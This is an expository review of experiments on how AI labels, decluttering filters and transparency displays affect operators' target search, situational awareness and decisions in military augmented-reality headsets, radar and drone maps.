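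People found at least as many tanks with the aid as without it, no matter how many tanks it left without icons. This makes sense because an aid that marks nothing leaves the picture unchanged.

Even when only a fairly small share of the icons were false, people missed more tanks than they had without the aid, although every tank in their scenes had a correct icon. They were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. The effect was strongest for distant objects, which were harder to check by eye.

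People spent an average of 11.8 seconds on each picture. As the aid got worse, the group with missing icons searched for longer and the group with false icons for less time. Monfort and colleagues suspect that the second group gave up. These participants also became more likely to accept a false icon as false icons became more common, and seem to have stopped checking. Cockpit regulators expect the opposite, that frequent false alerts will make crews suspicious.

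Lack of time cannot explain the harm, because the study set no time limit and no picture had more than eight icons. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a false label does harm beyond the seconds an operator spends on it, and the case for a high confidence threshold is stronger than it appeared from the earlier arithmetic.

The size of the effect is less certain. The participants had little at stake, and Monfort and colleagues accept that soldiers would be more motivated, though they expect the extra effort to be tiring. Adding marked houses also meant removing tanks, because each set of nine pictures had 36 places for a tank or an error. At the lowest reliability, the group with false icons had 9 tanks to find, while the other group had 36. Research on medical images suggests that people are more likely to stop searching early when targets are rare, so the scarcity of tanks may account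 for some of the harm. Rare targets and false labels often occur together on a battlefield too, but a designer choosing a threshold needs to know the effect of false labels alone.

Real software had produced a similar pattern two decades earlier. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested 12 observers on radar images from US Air Force test flights in Florida. Every image contained a missile launcher and two other vehicles, and the observers had to find the launcher. In half the trials, boxes marked the four spots that a detection algorithm had scored highest. Observers found the launcher 79 percent of the time both with and without the boxes.

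Accuracy varied widely around this average. When all four boxes were on bare terrain or trees, accuracy was 71 percent, lower than with no boxes. When three of the boxes were on the three vehicles, it was 88 percent. However, these cases used different images, and the algorithm may have failed on images that people also find hard.

The results also depended on the terrain. On open ground, observers found the launcher in every image where all four boxes were false, but in only 86 percent of the images with a box on each vehicle. Among scattered trees and bushes, they found it in 51 percent of the images where all the boxes were false and 82 percent of those with a box on each vehicle. False boxes seem to do little harm where the target is easy to see, which fits what Monfort and colleagues found about distance.

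See and colleagues also review older radar experiments on how many false labels are too many. In one from 1986, observers correctly picked out the target 93 percent of the time when the software added no false labels, 90 percent with one per image, and 67 percent with three, which was no better than having no aid. In another, from 1980, the aid made people faster and more accurate when each image had one false label, but did not help significantly when it had four or eight. Participants said that more than four false labels distracted them, but they also found it disconcerting to have too few. These limits come from still images viewed one at a time, and may not apply to a headset that a soldier wears on patrol.

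### Following a wrong label

The group with false icons did badly partly because their screens were full of them. A single false label can also do harm if the operator believes it. In their 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues had 56 students search a room of 48 objects. For half of the students, the aid was wrong in 17 percent of trials. In those trials the target was absent, but the aid indicated an object that looked like it. The correct response was to report that the target was absent.

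Of the aids, the arrow helped these students most when it was correct and hurt their accuracy most when it was wrong. They were right 89 percent of the time with a correct arrow and 13 percent with a wrong one, even though the researchers had warned them that the aids might be unreliable. A picture of the target gave no location, so the students had to compare objects. Their accuracy was 80 percent when the picture was correct and 43 percent when it was wrong (one sentence in the paper implies 57 percent).

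Students who resisted a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who followed it took 11. An operator with 15 seconds to decide may not have time to resist it. Even so, students with the unreliable arrow were right about 76 percent of the time overall, compared with roughly 65 percent without an aid. If a test reported only average accuracy, its results would favor the arrow without showing that students hardly ever caught its mistakes.

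### Overlooking what has no label

Even when every label is correct, attentional tunnelling can make people miss objects that have no label. Researchers often cite an experiment that Yeh and Wickens published in 2001, one of a series on military target search in a virtual landscape. According to Warden and colleagues, labels in a head-mounted display helped people more than similar labels on a display below eye level, but also made them worse at detecting small unlabelled targets. Their 2023 paper adds that the missed targets included high-priority threats.

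Monfort and colleagues' participants coped well with unlabelled tanks, which appears to conflict with these findings. But they were looking for tanks and knew that the aid missed some, and tunnelling is more of a danger for things that a person does not expect.

Designers have proposed soft highlighting as a remedy. It marks an object with a faint glow instead of a hard-edged box, in the hope of drawing less attention away from everything else. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* compared the two kinds of label in virtual reality. Its 40 soldiers had to judge from an approaching figure's camouflage whether to shoot him or let him pass, and to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. They did both tasks with yellow boxes, with a yellow glow and with no labels. In both labelled conditions, about a third of the civilians walking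 around the scene had false labels.

The labels made almost no difference. The soldiers misjudged the figure about equally often in all three conditions, and took about as long to look at him. They reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows, and this rate did not differ significantly between conditions either. With boxes, they let the figure come slightly closer before deciding (25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without labels).

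This does not show that the false labels were harmless. The figure always started from one of four places beside a central corridor, and the other civilians stayed out of the corridor, so the soldiers could tell the true label from the false ones by position alone. The labels also did not indicate whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, which was the hard part of the task. The experiment had no condition with the true label alone, so any small benefit from that label could have hidden a small harm from the false ones.

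The window task was also too easy to reveal much tunnelling. A civilian appeared in about 80 percent of trials, in one of only four windows, and kept moving. Soldiers reported 72 percent of the civilians they did not look at directly. The researchers also discarded trials in which a soldier took more than five seconds to look at the approaching figure, or never did. They meant to remove trials with technical faults or drowsy soldiers, but clutter could cause the same delay. They discarded a similar share of trials in each condition, so this probably did not hide a large effect.

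Soldiers found soft highlighting more frustrating than having no labels, and several complained of discomfort, perhaps because the simulated glow seemed to flicker. It may also have made tunnelling worse. With the glow, soldiers reported 90 percent of civilians who appeared at a random time, but only 81 percent of those whom the software timed to appear while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. Soft highlighting had worked well in earlier searches of still images, and a smoother glow might do better, but designers should not assume that a fainter label distracts less.

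Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *On the Go with AR*, tested awareness with a much less expected object. They had 24 adults wear a HoloLens 2 and walk through an L-shaped indoor space, looking for 12 glowing "gems", half real lamps and half virtual. On some walks the headset added only a few virtual objects. On others it covered about two thirds of the walls with virtual images and changed the look of the furniture. On every walk, a virtual Godzilla 1.9 metres tall stood in a side passage. The researchers did not mention it beforehand, but asked after each walk whether people had seen anything noteworthy.

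People found about as many gems on the crowded walks as on the others, though they turned their heads more. Eight people never noticed Godzilla in any of their eight walks. The other 16 were significantly more likely to first notice it on a walk with few virtual objects. On half the walks, people also had to stay inside a virtual ring that moved along the route, and only one person first noticed Godzilla during that task. A second task may therefore reduce awareness even more than a crowded view does.

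The crowding in this experiment came from decoration instead of labels, and Godzilla was also virtual, so the result is only indirect evidence that labels could hide a real person or vehicle. It is better evidence about how to run such tests, because if Kim and colleagues had counted only the gems, they would have concluded that the only drawback of the crowded view was some extra head movement.

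### Making some labels stand out

If the problem is that all the labels are equally prominent, a designer can make the important ones stand out. In *What to Distinguish and How?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built SceneGlance, a headset system that does this for people with low vision. Unlike most aids in these experiments, it runs a real detector. On test images of kitchens, the detector missed 29 percent of the objects it should have marked, and 30 percent of its detections were wrong.

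In the main experiment, 12 people with low vision studied a kitchen counter holding 30 to 33 objects for as long as they wanted, then described it from memory. Roughly a third of the objects were of high importance, such as knives and glasses, and another third were of lower importance, such as bowls and spoons. The rest, such as fruit and a sponge, were unimportant and unmarked. Participants did the task without the headset, with the headset marking all the important objects the same way, and with the headset marking those of high importance more prominently.

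With the graded marks, people first noticed a high-importance object in 79 percent of trials, compared with 45 percent with uniform marks and 21 percent without the headset. Only the difference between graded marks and no headset was statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that graded marks are better than uniform ones. However, half the participants said that uniform marks left them confused about where to look first, which suggests a reason why graded marks might be better.

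The memory results are less encouraging. With either kind of mark, people recalled a share of the objects on the counter that was 8 or 9 percentage points smaller than without the headset. Most of the loss was among the unmarked objects. Knives, glasses and other objects of high importance made up a larger share of what people remembered, but people did not remember significantly more of them. The marks seem to have raised that share mainly by making people forget the other objects.

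That trade-off may be acceptable for someone about to cook, but not for a soldier whose next threat may have no label. People with normal sight might lose less, because they can recognise unmarked objects more easily. The marks also interfered with each other. One participant mistook the outlines of two neighbouring glasses for a pitcher, and solid marks hid the lids that distinguish jars from glasses. Several correct labels on a crowded display can therefore mislead when seen together.

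A label can also show how sure the software is. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano added simulated threat assessments, with their uncertainty, to the camouflage task. Participants seemed to rely on the assessments more when the figure was far away and hard to make out, which is when people most need help but are least able to check it.

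Showing uncertainty can also slow decisions. In a 1997 experiment that See and colleagues describe, people could call up the software's closest match for each marked object and its confidence in that match. They were more accurate than without an aid but took about 25 percent longer to decide, perhaps because they had to request the information.

### What people felt and how well they did

In these experiments, users' own ratings were a poor guide to whether a display helped them, although ratings are easier to collect than measurements of what users miss. Monfort and colleagues' two groups gave similar ratings of trust and workload, even though the group with false icons was far more likely to miss a tank. The group with missing icons did well but reported a greater drain on their mental resources. A designer who relied on these ratings would have seen little reason to avoid false icons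 and might even have preferred them.

Observers in See and colleagues' experiment felt more confident with the boxes, at 4.4 on a six-point scale compared with 4.1 without them, but were no more accurate. The boxes raised confidence most among the scattered trees, from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy there stayed at 62 or 63 percent.

People can also underrate themselves. The ring in Kim and colleagues' experiment made walkers feel less successful at finding gems, but they found as many with it as without it. The crowded view made them less likely to notice Godzilla but did not change their ratings. This is not surprising, because people cannot report missing something they did not know was there.

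This gap matters most if operators set the threshold themselves. Monfort and colleagues note that some sensors then in development would let soldiers adjust how readily the software marks a target. Soldiers might choose a sensitive setting because a missed enemy can kill them while a false label is only annoying. They would then see more false labels and find fewer targets, without feeling that anything had gone wrong. Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting the setting, training soldiers to use it, or both.

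### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who took part, how long people had, and whether anybody checked what they noticed beyond the labels.

| Study | Participants | Source of labels | Time limit | Scored anything without a label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues | 12 observers | Real algorithm | None | Yes, the launcher when all boxes were false |
| Monfort and colleagues | 140 students and online workers | Simulated | None | Yes, unmarked tanks |
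| Warden and colleagues, 2022 | 24 students, staff and others | Simulated | None reported | Only when there was no aid |
| *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* | 40 soldiers | Simulated | About 16 or 22 seconds, until the figure arrived | Yes, civilians in windows |
| Warden and colleagues, 2023 | 56 students | Simulated | None reported | Only when there was no aid |
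| Graybeal and colleagues | 29 soldiers | Simulated | 60 seconds | Only when there was no aid |
| Kim and colleagues | 24 adults | None; virtual decoration | 60 seconds with the ring | Yes, gems and Godzilla |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 people with low vision | Real detector | None | Yes, memory of unmarked objects |

Of the two experiments in the table that tested soldiers, one found a large benefit and the other almost no effect, while the clearest harm was among civilians. Training might explain this, but the soldiers also had easier labels. Graybeal and colleagues gave them one label at a time, and the soldiers in virtual reality could ignore the false labels because of where those labels appeared. Soldiers also took part in Yeh's series, where labels did draw attention away from other threats.

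How the experiments were scored explains more of the difference in their results. An arrow or a single label appears only to help when the scene contains nothing else worth noticing. Researchers found drawbacks when they made some labels wrong or checked whether people had noticed something the display did not point to. Even then, the drawbacks were small if people could easily see for themselves whether a label was right.

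Time limits probably matter as well, but none of these experiments compared the same labels with and without a deadline, so they provide little evidence of how much. The theory predicts that extra labels do more harm when time is short, so the experiments without a limit may underestimate the harm from reading them.

None of these experiments set out to vary the number of correct but irrelevant labels, like the scanner's labels on combs and wallets. Monfort and colleagues' correct icons all marked tanks. SceneGlance put correct labels on less important objects, but it marked the same categories of object in both headset conditions. Wu and colleagues did not try marking only high-importance objects, which would have shown whether the marks on bowls and spoons helped or hindered.

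See and colleagues came closest, because some of their boxes marked real vehicles that were not the target. Accuracy rose from 80 percent when the boxes included the launcher and one other vehicle to 88 percent when they included both of the others. But there were always four boxes, so each extra vehicle replaced a false label. The researchers had also told observers to look for three bright spots close together, so the other vehicles were clues to the launcher, whereas a labelled comb gives no clue to where a knife is.

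It is also unclear whether irrelevant labels would do as much harm as false ones. An operator may be able to dismiss the word "comb" without looking at the object, whereas rejecting a tank icon on a house requires looking at the house. But there can be far more irrelevant labels than false ones. To measure their effect, researchers would need to keep the scene and the weapons the same, add correct labels to more and more harmless objects, limit the time, and count the weapons people missed with and without labels.

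## Experiments: maps and tactical displays thinned by software

Most of the symbols on a naval air-defence map are correct but unimportant. The software may have correctly identified an airliner keeping to its lane, but its symbol still gets in the way of an officer looking for an attacker. Researchers can keep the aircraft the same and change only how prominent the harmless ones are, so experiments on these maps come closer than the headset experiments to measuring the harm that correct but irrelevant items do.

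### How a filter works

Radar software discards a good deal before anything reaches the map. Bung Tidblom and Jansson describe the process in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (2021), a thesis on the crews of radar aircraft. The radar produces plots, small dots that each mark a position, and the software has to separate real targets from terrain, waves and birds. It then joins plots that seem to come from one object into a track, an icon with an estimated position, speed and course.

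A decluttering filter scores the finished symbols for threat or relevance and hides, dims or shrinks any that fall below a cut-off. It rescores them as new data arrive, so a symbol returns to its normal appearance if its score rises above the cut-off.

The scoring rules can be simple. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) lists changes that may mean an aircraft has become more threatening, such as leaving an air lane, turning inbound, speeding up or switching on fire control radar. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher used studies of how US Navy officers judge such threats to model this process and propose display guidelines.

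Suppose a filter gives an aircraft 2 points for leaving its lane, 3 for heading toward the ship and 5 for switching on fire control radar, and dims everything that scores less than 4. An airliner that leaves its lane to avoid a storm scores 2 and stays dim. If it then turns toward the ship, it scores 5 and brightens. If it weaves between storm clouds, its score alternates between 2 and 5, and its symbol flickers. The designer can prevent this with two cut-offs, so that a symbol brightens at 4 but dims only when its score falls below 2. Some aircraft will stay bright after they no longer matter, but that is safer than brightening them late.

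### Dimming aircraft on a naval display

In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (2005), St. John, Smallman and colleagues gave 27 experienced US Navy users a realistic simulated air-defence task on a crowded map. An algorithm continuously assessed the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of less threatening ones. Responses to threatening aircraft were 25 percent timelier than on the same display without dimming, and the benefit was especially large for threats away from the centre of the display. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the dimmed version.

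The algorithm used rough rules and its ranking could be wrong, so the users distrusted its assessments and spot-checked them. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats, but a much larger effect on how soon they responded to a threat.

Woods and colleagues argue that skilled people can pass over irrelevant items if a display is well organised. The Navy users were skilled, yet they responded sooner when the harmless aircraft were faint, which suggests that passing over full-strength symbols takes time even for experts. But the software removed nothing from the map, so the experiment supports organising data by importance, as Woods and colleagues recommend, and provides no evidence for hiding it.

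The users may also have made spot checks partly because the algorithm was crude. People who know that a filter follows a few simple rules have an obvious reason to check it. They have less reason to check a filter that has been right 99 times in a row, and they may have stopped by the time it makes a mistake. Monfort and colleagues' participants seem to have stopped checking an aid that was wrong far more often than such a filter.

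### Learning what drone operators want to see

A drone operator's map is harder to thin than an air-defence map, because a symbol's relevance depends on more than threat. The operator uses the map to make sense of video from the drone, but many other units share the map and add their own items to it. Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *GiCoMAF*, explain that most such maps let operators hide information only in layers. If all allied units are in one layer, the operator can show either every unit or none. The operator also has to switch layers by hand during the busiest parts of a mission. Earlier research by the same group found that some operators ignore the map and rely on the video.

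Zak and colleagues designed a filter that evaluates each item separately. To train it, they asked 13 professional military drone operators to support a battalion taking an urban neighbourhood in a 12-minute simulation. The scenario paused from time to time, and the operators rated items on the map as very important, important, neutral or disturbing. They also drew a line around the area that interested them at that moment. The operators gave 1,203 ratings over 88 pauses.

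One model learned to predict the ratings from 35 measures of the situation, which could include an item's distance from the drone's camera or the number of other items nearby. Another model divided the map into squares 25 metres across and estimated the chance that each was inside the operator's area of interest.

Zak and colleagues compared four kinds of model for predicting the ratings. Because hiding a very important item is the worst mistake a filter can make, they set the heaviest penalty for classing such an item as disturbing. Two of the models classed almost every item as very important, so a filter based on either would rarely hide anything, vital or not.

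The model Zak and colleagues chose distinguished between items, but not reliably. It had a 25.9 percent rate of reversals, in which it classed an item that operators had called important as disturbing, or the other way round. It also gave the four ratings nearly equal probabilities, so a slight change in the data could change the rating it chose. Zak and colleagues consider this error reasonable for a model of human preferences trained on few observations. That may be true, but the rate is high for software that removes items from a military map.

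More data might reduce the errors, but the model would still learn what operators want to see. This is a deeper problem because, in the experiments on labels, people's opinions of a display were a poor guide to how well they did with it. Operators also cannot rate an item as important before anything has happened to make it important.

Even with perfect ratings, designers would still need a rule for what to display. Zak and colleagues propose three rules for combining the two models. One shows more detail inside the area of interest and only very important items elsewhere. Another does the opposite, because the operator is already concentrating on that area and extra symbols there would distract, while a neutral item farther away could become important as the mission develops. The third and strictest shows only important items in currently relevant areas. Zak and colleagues left the choice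 to later experiments and suggested that the best rule might vary with the mission and even the organisation.

### When the filter fades something that matters

Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025), in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, deliberately built mistakes into their filter, a mock-up that used no real AI. They worked with Saab, a Swedish company that makes military radars. Their six participants were Saab employees, five with operational experience of such systems and one human factors engineer who replaced an operator at the last minute.

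Each participant saw a map with 150 targets. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five of them, and the participant had to click on those five before the next set appeared. A one-minute round had 30 ringed targets. In half of these rounds, the filter enlarged three of the five ringed targets in each set and faded the other two and their rings, along with the rest of the map. To vary the workload, Hallenberg and Palmgren also had participants listen to a string of letters during some rounds and report when a letter matched the one before it. In the harder version, participants reported when a letter matched the one two places back.

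| Listening task | Scored higher with the filter | Scored higher without it | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Match the previous letter | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Match the letter two places back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter helps when workload is high. The table is weak evidence for this, since with six people, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The pattern across targets is clearer. In the rounds with a listening task, nobody missed a target that the filter had enlarged. But the faded targets were harder to find than ringed targets on the unfiltered map.

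A higher total can therefore hide a loss. Suppose an operator without the filter finds 60 percent of the ringed targets, or 18 out of 30. With the filter, the same operator finds all 18 enlarged targets but only 3 of the 12 faded ones. The total rises to 21, but the share of faded targets found falls from 60 percent to 25 percent. The operator finds about seven more enlarged targets and about four fewer faded ones, so the filter does more harm than good if missing a faded target is, on average, more than about 1.7 times as harmful as missing an enlarged one.

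Missing a faded target may well do that much harm. A filter concentrates an operator's misses among the objects that the software has wrongly faded, whereas without one the misses depend on where the operator happens to look. An enemy who learns how the software scores aircraft will try to get its own aircraft faded.

The filter also changed how much control participants felt they had. Without the listening task, all six rated their control at least as high with the unfiltered map as with the filtered one, although four of them scored better with the filter. With the harder listening task, the ratings clearly favoured the filter. Operators who try a filter when their workload is light may therefore reject one that they would want under a heavier workload.

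### Changes that nobody sees

A filter that responds to events keeps changing the map, and people are bad at noticing changes. Normally a change catches the eye because something moves or flickers. A viewer who is looking elsewhere at that moment can detect the change only by comparing the scene with their memory of it, and people remember few details. Psychologists call the resulting failures change blindness.

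St. John and Smallman review laboratory versions of air-defence monitoring in which people had only a map. After interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes, people missed as many as 48 percent of the significant changes that had occurred during the interruption. They missed 30 percent even while monitoring the map live. People also overestimate how well they detect changes, so they may not ask for help.

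A filter can help by brightening the symbol of an aircraft that has just become more threatening, which draws the operator's attention to it. But an operator who looks away during the change will look back at a bright symbol with no sign that it has changed. A symbol that disappears is worse, because the aircraft may have left, the radar may have lost it, or the filter may have hidden it as no longer important. Dimming can also be ambiguous. When Hallenberg and Palmgren faded the less important entries in a target list, operators mistook them for targets that were no longer active.

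The same operators had trouble when the layout changed. They could not easily tell what had happened when entries in the list changed places, and suggested small arrows with numbers to show how far each entry had moved. Hallenberg and Palmgren also tested a screen divided into several windows that could each switch to a new target or area. Operators could follow a change in one window, but they were confused when two windows changed at once and lost track of all three when three changed together. Vista avoided part of this problem by keeping its panels in the same relative positions as they expanded, and a filter that only dims symbols has the same advantage.

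Updating the filter less often would reduce the number of changes on the map, but the map would then lag behind events. *Towards Enhancement of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operators' Situation Awareness* (2020) reports a test of two update rates for a filter on drone operators' maps. The higher rate was better for both situational awareness and workload. At least at these rates, outdated information seems to have been worse for operators than frequent changes.

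Software can also record changes for the operator. St. John and Smallman helped develop CHEX, a tool that lists changes in a table beside the map. Each row gives the aircraft's number, the time and a short description, and clicking on it circles the aircraft on the map. In one experiment, people who saw a circle around every changed aircraft took 29 percent longer to find critical changes than people using CHEX. The circles cluttered the map and did not show which change was most urgent or which came first. An instant replay of the missed period was worse than no tool, because people had to spot the changes at high speed while the live situation continued.

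Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tried showing a cue only to people who needed it. They had 25 military students and veterans protect a convoy while working in a simulated command centre with several large screens. An eye tracker recorded where each participant looked on the main map display. When something critical happened, such as the loss of a drone, the display added a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds.

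Participants performed significantly better with these cues, and 88 percent of them did not notice the cues. This is impressive for an aid meant to be unobtrusive, but it makes it harder to be sure how the cues worked. The method infers what people have noticed from where they look, and this inference can be wrong. People can look straight at an object without taking it in, and the soldiers in Gardony and colleagues' experiment reported most of the civilians they never looked at directly. A gaze-based system would have sent those soldiers many cues they did not need.

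### When more information helped

CHEX keeps changes off the map until the user asks for them, but its designers found a task in which this worked less well. People supervised a team on a mission and received messages from its members. After an interruption, they did better when new messages appeared on the map immediately than when they had to select each one. The better version still hid older messages until the user wanted them, and important messages were easier to see on it than on a "whiteboard" that kept everything on the map.

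St. John and Smallman suggest that the difference depends on what the user is doing. Reading new messages is the task for someone catching up after an interruption, but it would interrupt the other work of someone monitoring live. The new messages were also much more likely to be relevant than an arbitrary symbol on a shared map, and users could retrieve anything the display had hidden.

A thinner map can also be slower to use. Wang and Lau compared four levels of detail in a display that showed where a lost person might be. People used the display to direct drones and searchers on foot. They made more accurate but slower decisions with the least detailed version. Workload was highest with the most detailed version and about equal across the other three.

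This seems to contradict the naval experiment, in which making most symbols fainter saved time. A possible explanation is that people with the plainest version of the search display had to work out more for themselves because they lacked the extra detail. The symbol of a harmless airliner offers no such help to an officer looking for an attacker. A designer who wants to save time therefore has to know whether an item merely delays the operator or answers a question the operator would otherwise have to answer alone.

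These experiments don't show whether automatic or user-controlled filtering is better. St. John and colleagues compared automatic dimming with no dimming, and Hallenberg and Palmgren made the same kind of comparison. Neither study gave operators a well-designed manual filter that let them control individual items instead of whole layers. Operators with time to spare might do better with such a filter, because only they know what they plan to do next, but they might never use it under pressure.

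### Who answers for what the filter hid

The main objection to filters is that they limit what the operator can consider, but the operator still has to answer for the decision. Suppose a filter scores symbols by threat and hides those that score low. A civilian bus near a target poses no threat, so the filter hides it, and an officer approves a strike that kills the passengers. The software worked as its designers intended, and the officer acted reasonably on what was visible. But threat was the wrong measure for this decision, because an officer deciding whether to fire needs to know about nearby civilians and friendly troops, and a threat filter removes their symbols.

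However, an unfiltered map doesn't remove the problem. An officer with ten seconds to read 150 symbols may never consider the bus, and will probably receive more of the blame because it was on the screen. Showing everything can shift responsibility to operators without giving them a realistic chance to exercise it. The objection is strongest when the operator cannot discover what was omitted, and much weaker when the software only makes some symbols less prominent.

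Radar operators have raised a version of this objection. Hallenberg and Palmgren told operators to assume the AI ranked targets correctly, but the operators kept asking what the ranking was based on. Some accepted that software might identify what they wanted to see now, but doubted that it could infer how they were planning ahead. The operators generally wanted to be able to override the software or turn it off.

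Dimming symbols instead of deleting them is the option with the most evidence behind it. The naval experiment shows that dimming can speed up responses while experts continue to check the software. Hallenberg and Palmgren's results are more worrying, because participants were less likely to find the faded targets even though they were still on the map. A busy operator may therefore miss a dimmed symbol, and an investigator who later finds a faint bus on a recording should not conclude that the operator could easily have seen it.

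A display could also show the operator what the filter has done, for example by listing the symbols it has dimmed in the past minute. None of these experiments tested such a list. The closest tested design, CHEX, lists changes in the behaviour of aircraft rather than actions by a filter. A list of dimmed symbols would give operators more to read, so it might have to be limited to those the filter had only just dimmed.

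Letting the operator restore symbols partly addresses the complaint about control, but these experiments again did not measure whether operators would use the option well. A single key that briefly returned every symbol to full strength would be quicker than switching layers, but it would not help an officer who never suspected there was a bus.

A simpler safeguard is to exempt symbols for friendly units, hospitals, known civilian vehicles and the like from filtering, at least while the operator is considering whether to fire. The software then doesn't have to judge their relevance, but it must still identify them correctly. In a city there may be hundreds of these symbols, and exempting them would bring back much of the clutter the filter was meant to remove.

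## Experiments: explanations, confidence scores and alternative answers

The radar operators who tried Hallenberg and Palmgren's map filter kept asking how it ranked the targets. Software can answer such questions by showing an explanation, a confidence score or alternative answers. These can help the operator check a recommendation, but a persuasive explanation can also make a wrong recommendation harder to reject.

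### Three levels of transparency

Researchers often sort this output into three levels, using the model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An "agent" is software that proposes plans or carries them out. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and what it proposes to do. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, the plan's chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

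A level 1 screen can be a simple map. FLEX-IT, a prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles, draws a dashed line along each possible route and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan. Chen and colleagues describe a level 2 design in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. The operator can then quickly see why the software didn't choose the closest vehicle.

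A level 3 example comes from a display for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Bhaskara (2017) describes it in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency. Red blocks beside an icon show the robot's predicted resource use, from one block for low use to three for severe use. One solid block and one semi-transparent block mean the prediction is certain for low use, with moderate use possible.

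Chen and colleagues expected extra information to raise workload by giving the operator more to process. They also suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasons in between. They did not expect transparency to always increase trust, since a display that reveals an agent's weaknesses should make people trust it less.

### Choosing between two plans

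Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these ideas in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants played an operator who sends several kinds of uncrewed vehicle on missions. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. In three of every eight missions, plan B was the right choice because of information that the agent did not use but participants received in separate messages, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

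Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The results come from Bhaskara's review. The last column here combines them, weighted by the ratio of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

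| Display | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants who saw only the plans did little better than the 63 percent they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Seeing the reasons helped participants accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while seeing the uncertainties helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong advice. Neither response time nor workload increased.

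This is the best result for transparency in the military experiments, but it depends on how the agent failed. The agent's explanations were always accurate, and it went wrong only when it had not considered something the participants knew. If the commander's latest order is missing from the agent's list of reasons, the operator can see that the agent overlooked it.

Other experiments in Bhaskara's review found that the highest level of detail did not help, or did harm. In one, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this benefit disappeared when it also gave the age of the report. In another, participants who saw how each route would affect a squad's supplies used more fuel than those who saw only the agent's reasons. With the squad robot, showing predictions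 improved situational awareness, but also showing how uncertain they were removed the advantage.

A more recent experiment shows that a display can raise accuracy without making people better at catching mistakes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission. A simulated aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along the route.

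In half the missions, students saw how much weight the aid gave to each of the three factors. In the other half, bar charts and symbols also showed which conditions the aid had considered and the scores it had calculated. A careful reader could catch the aid's mistakes because any condition it had missed was also missing from the chart.

With the charts, students accepted correct advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen.

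Signal detection theory separates the two halves of this result. Let $H$ be the share of right recommendations that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong ones that they accept, and let $z$ convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower $c$ means that they lean more towards agreeing. In an invented example, if charts raise $H$ from 75 to 85 percent while $F$ stays at 40 percent, $d'$ rises from 0.93 to 1.29 and $c$ falls from −0.21 to −0.39. The students' $d'$ also rose and their $c$ fell. They made better choices overall, but an operator whose main job is to stop wrong recommendations would not have benefited.

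The form of an explanation may matter as much as its quantity. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also found that people made correct decisions faster and had a lower workload when the automation was more transparent. The likely reason is that it used icons and graphs, whereas most earlier experiments used text.

Showing the information without a recommendation does not seem to help. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although they had expected it to help most without one. Participants who had no recommendation did seem to study the information more closely.

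### Deadlines and averages

When Bhaskara wrote in 2017, nobody had tested whether time pressure would cancel the benefits of transparency. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* has since compared limits of 25 and 12 seconds per decision. With 12 seconds, people used the aid's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

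This gives designers little reason to remove explanations as soon as time is short, or to rely on them to protect a hurried operator. It also leaves Chen and colleagues' suggestion untested. To test it, researchers would have to show people under a deadline the plan and its likely outcome without the reasons, but the fuller display in the 2024 experiment showed the likely outcome and the reasons together.

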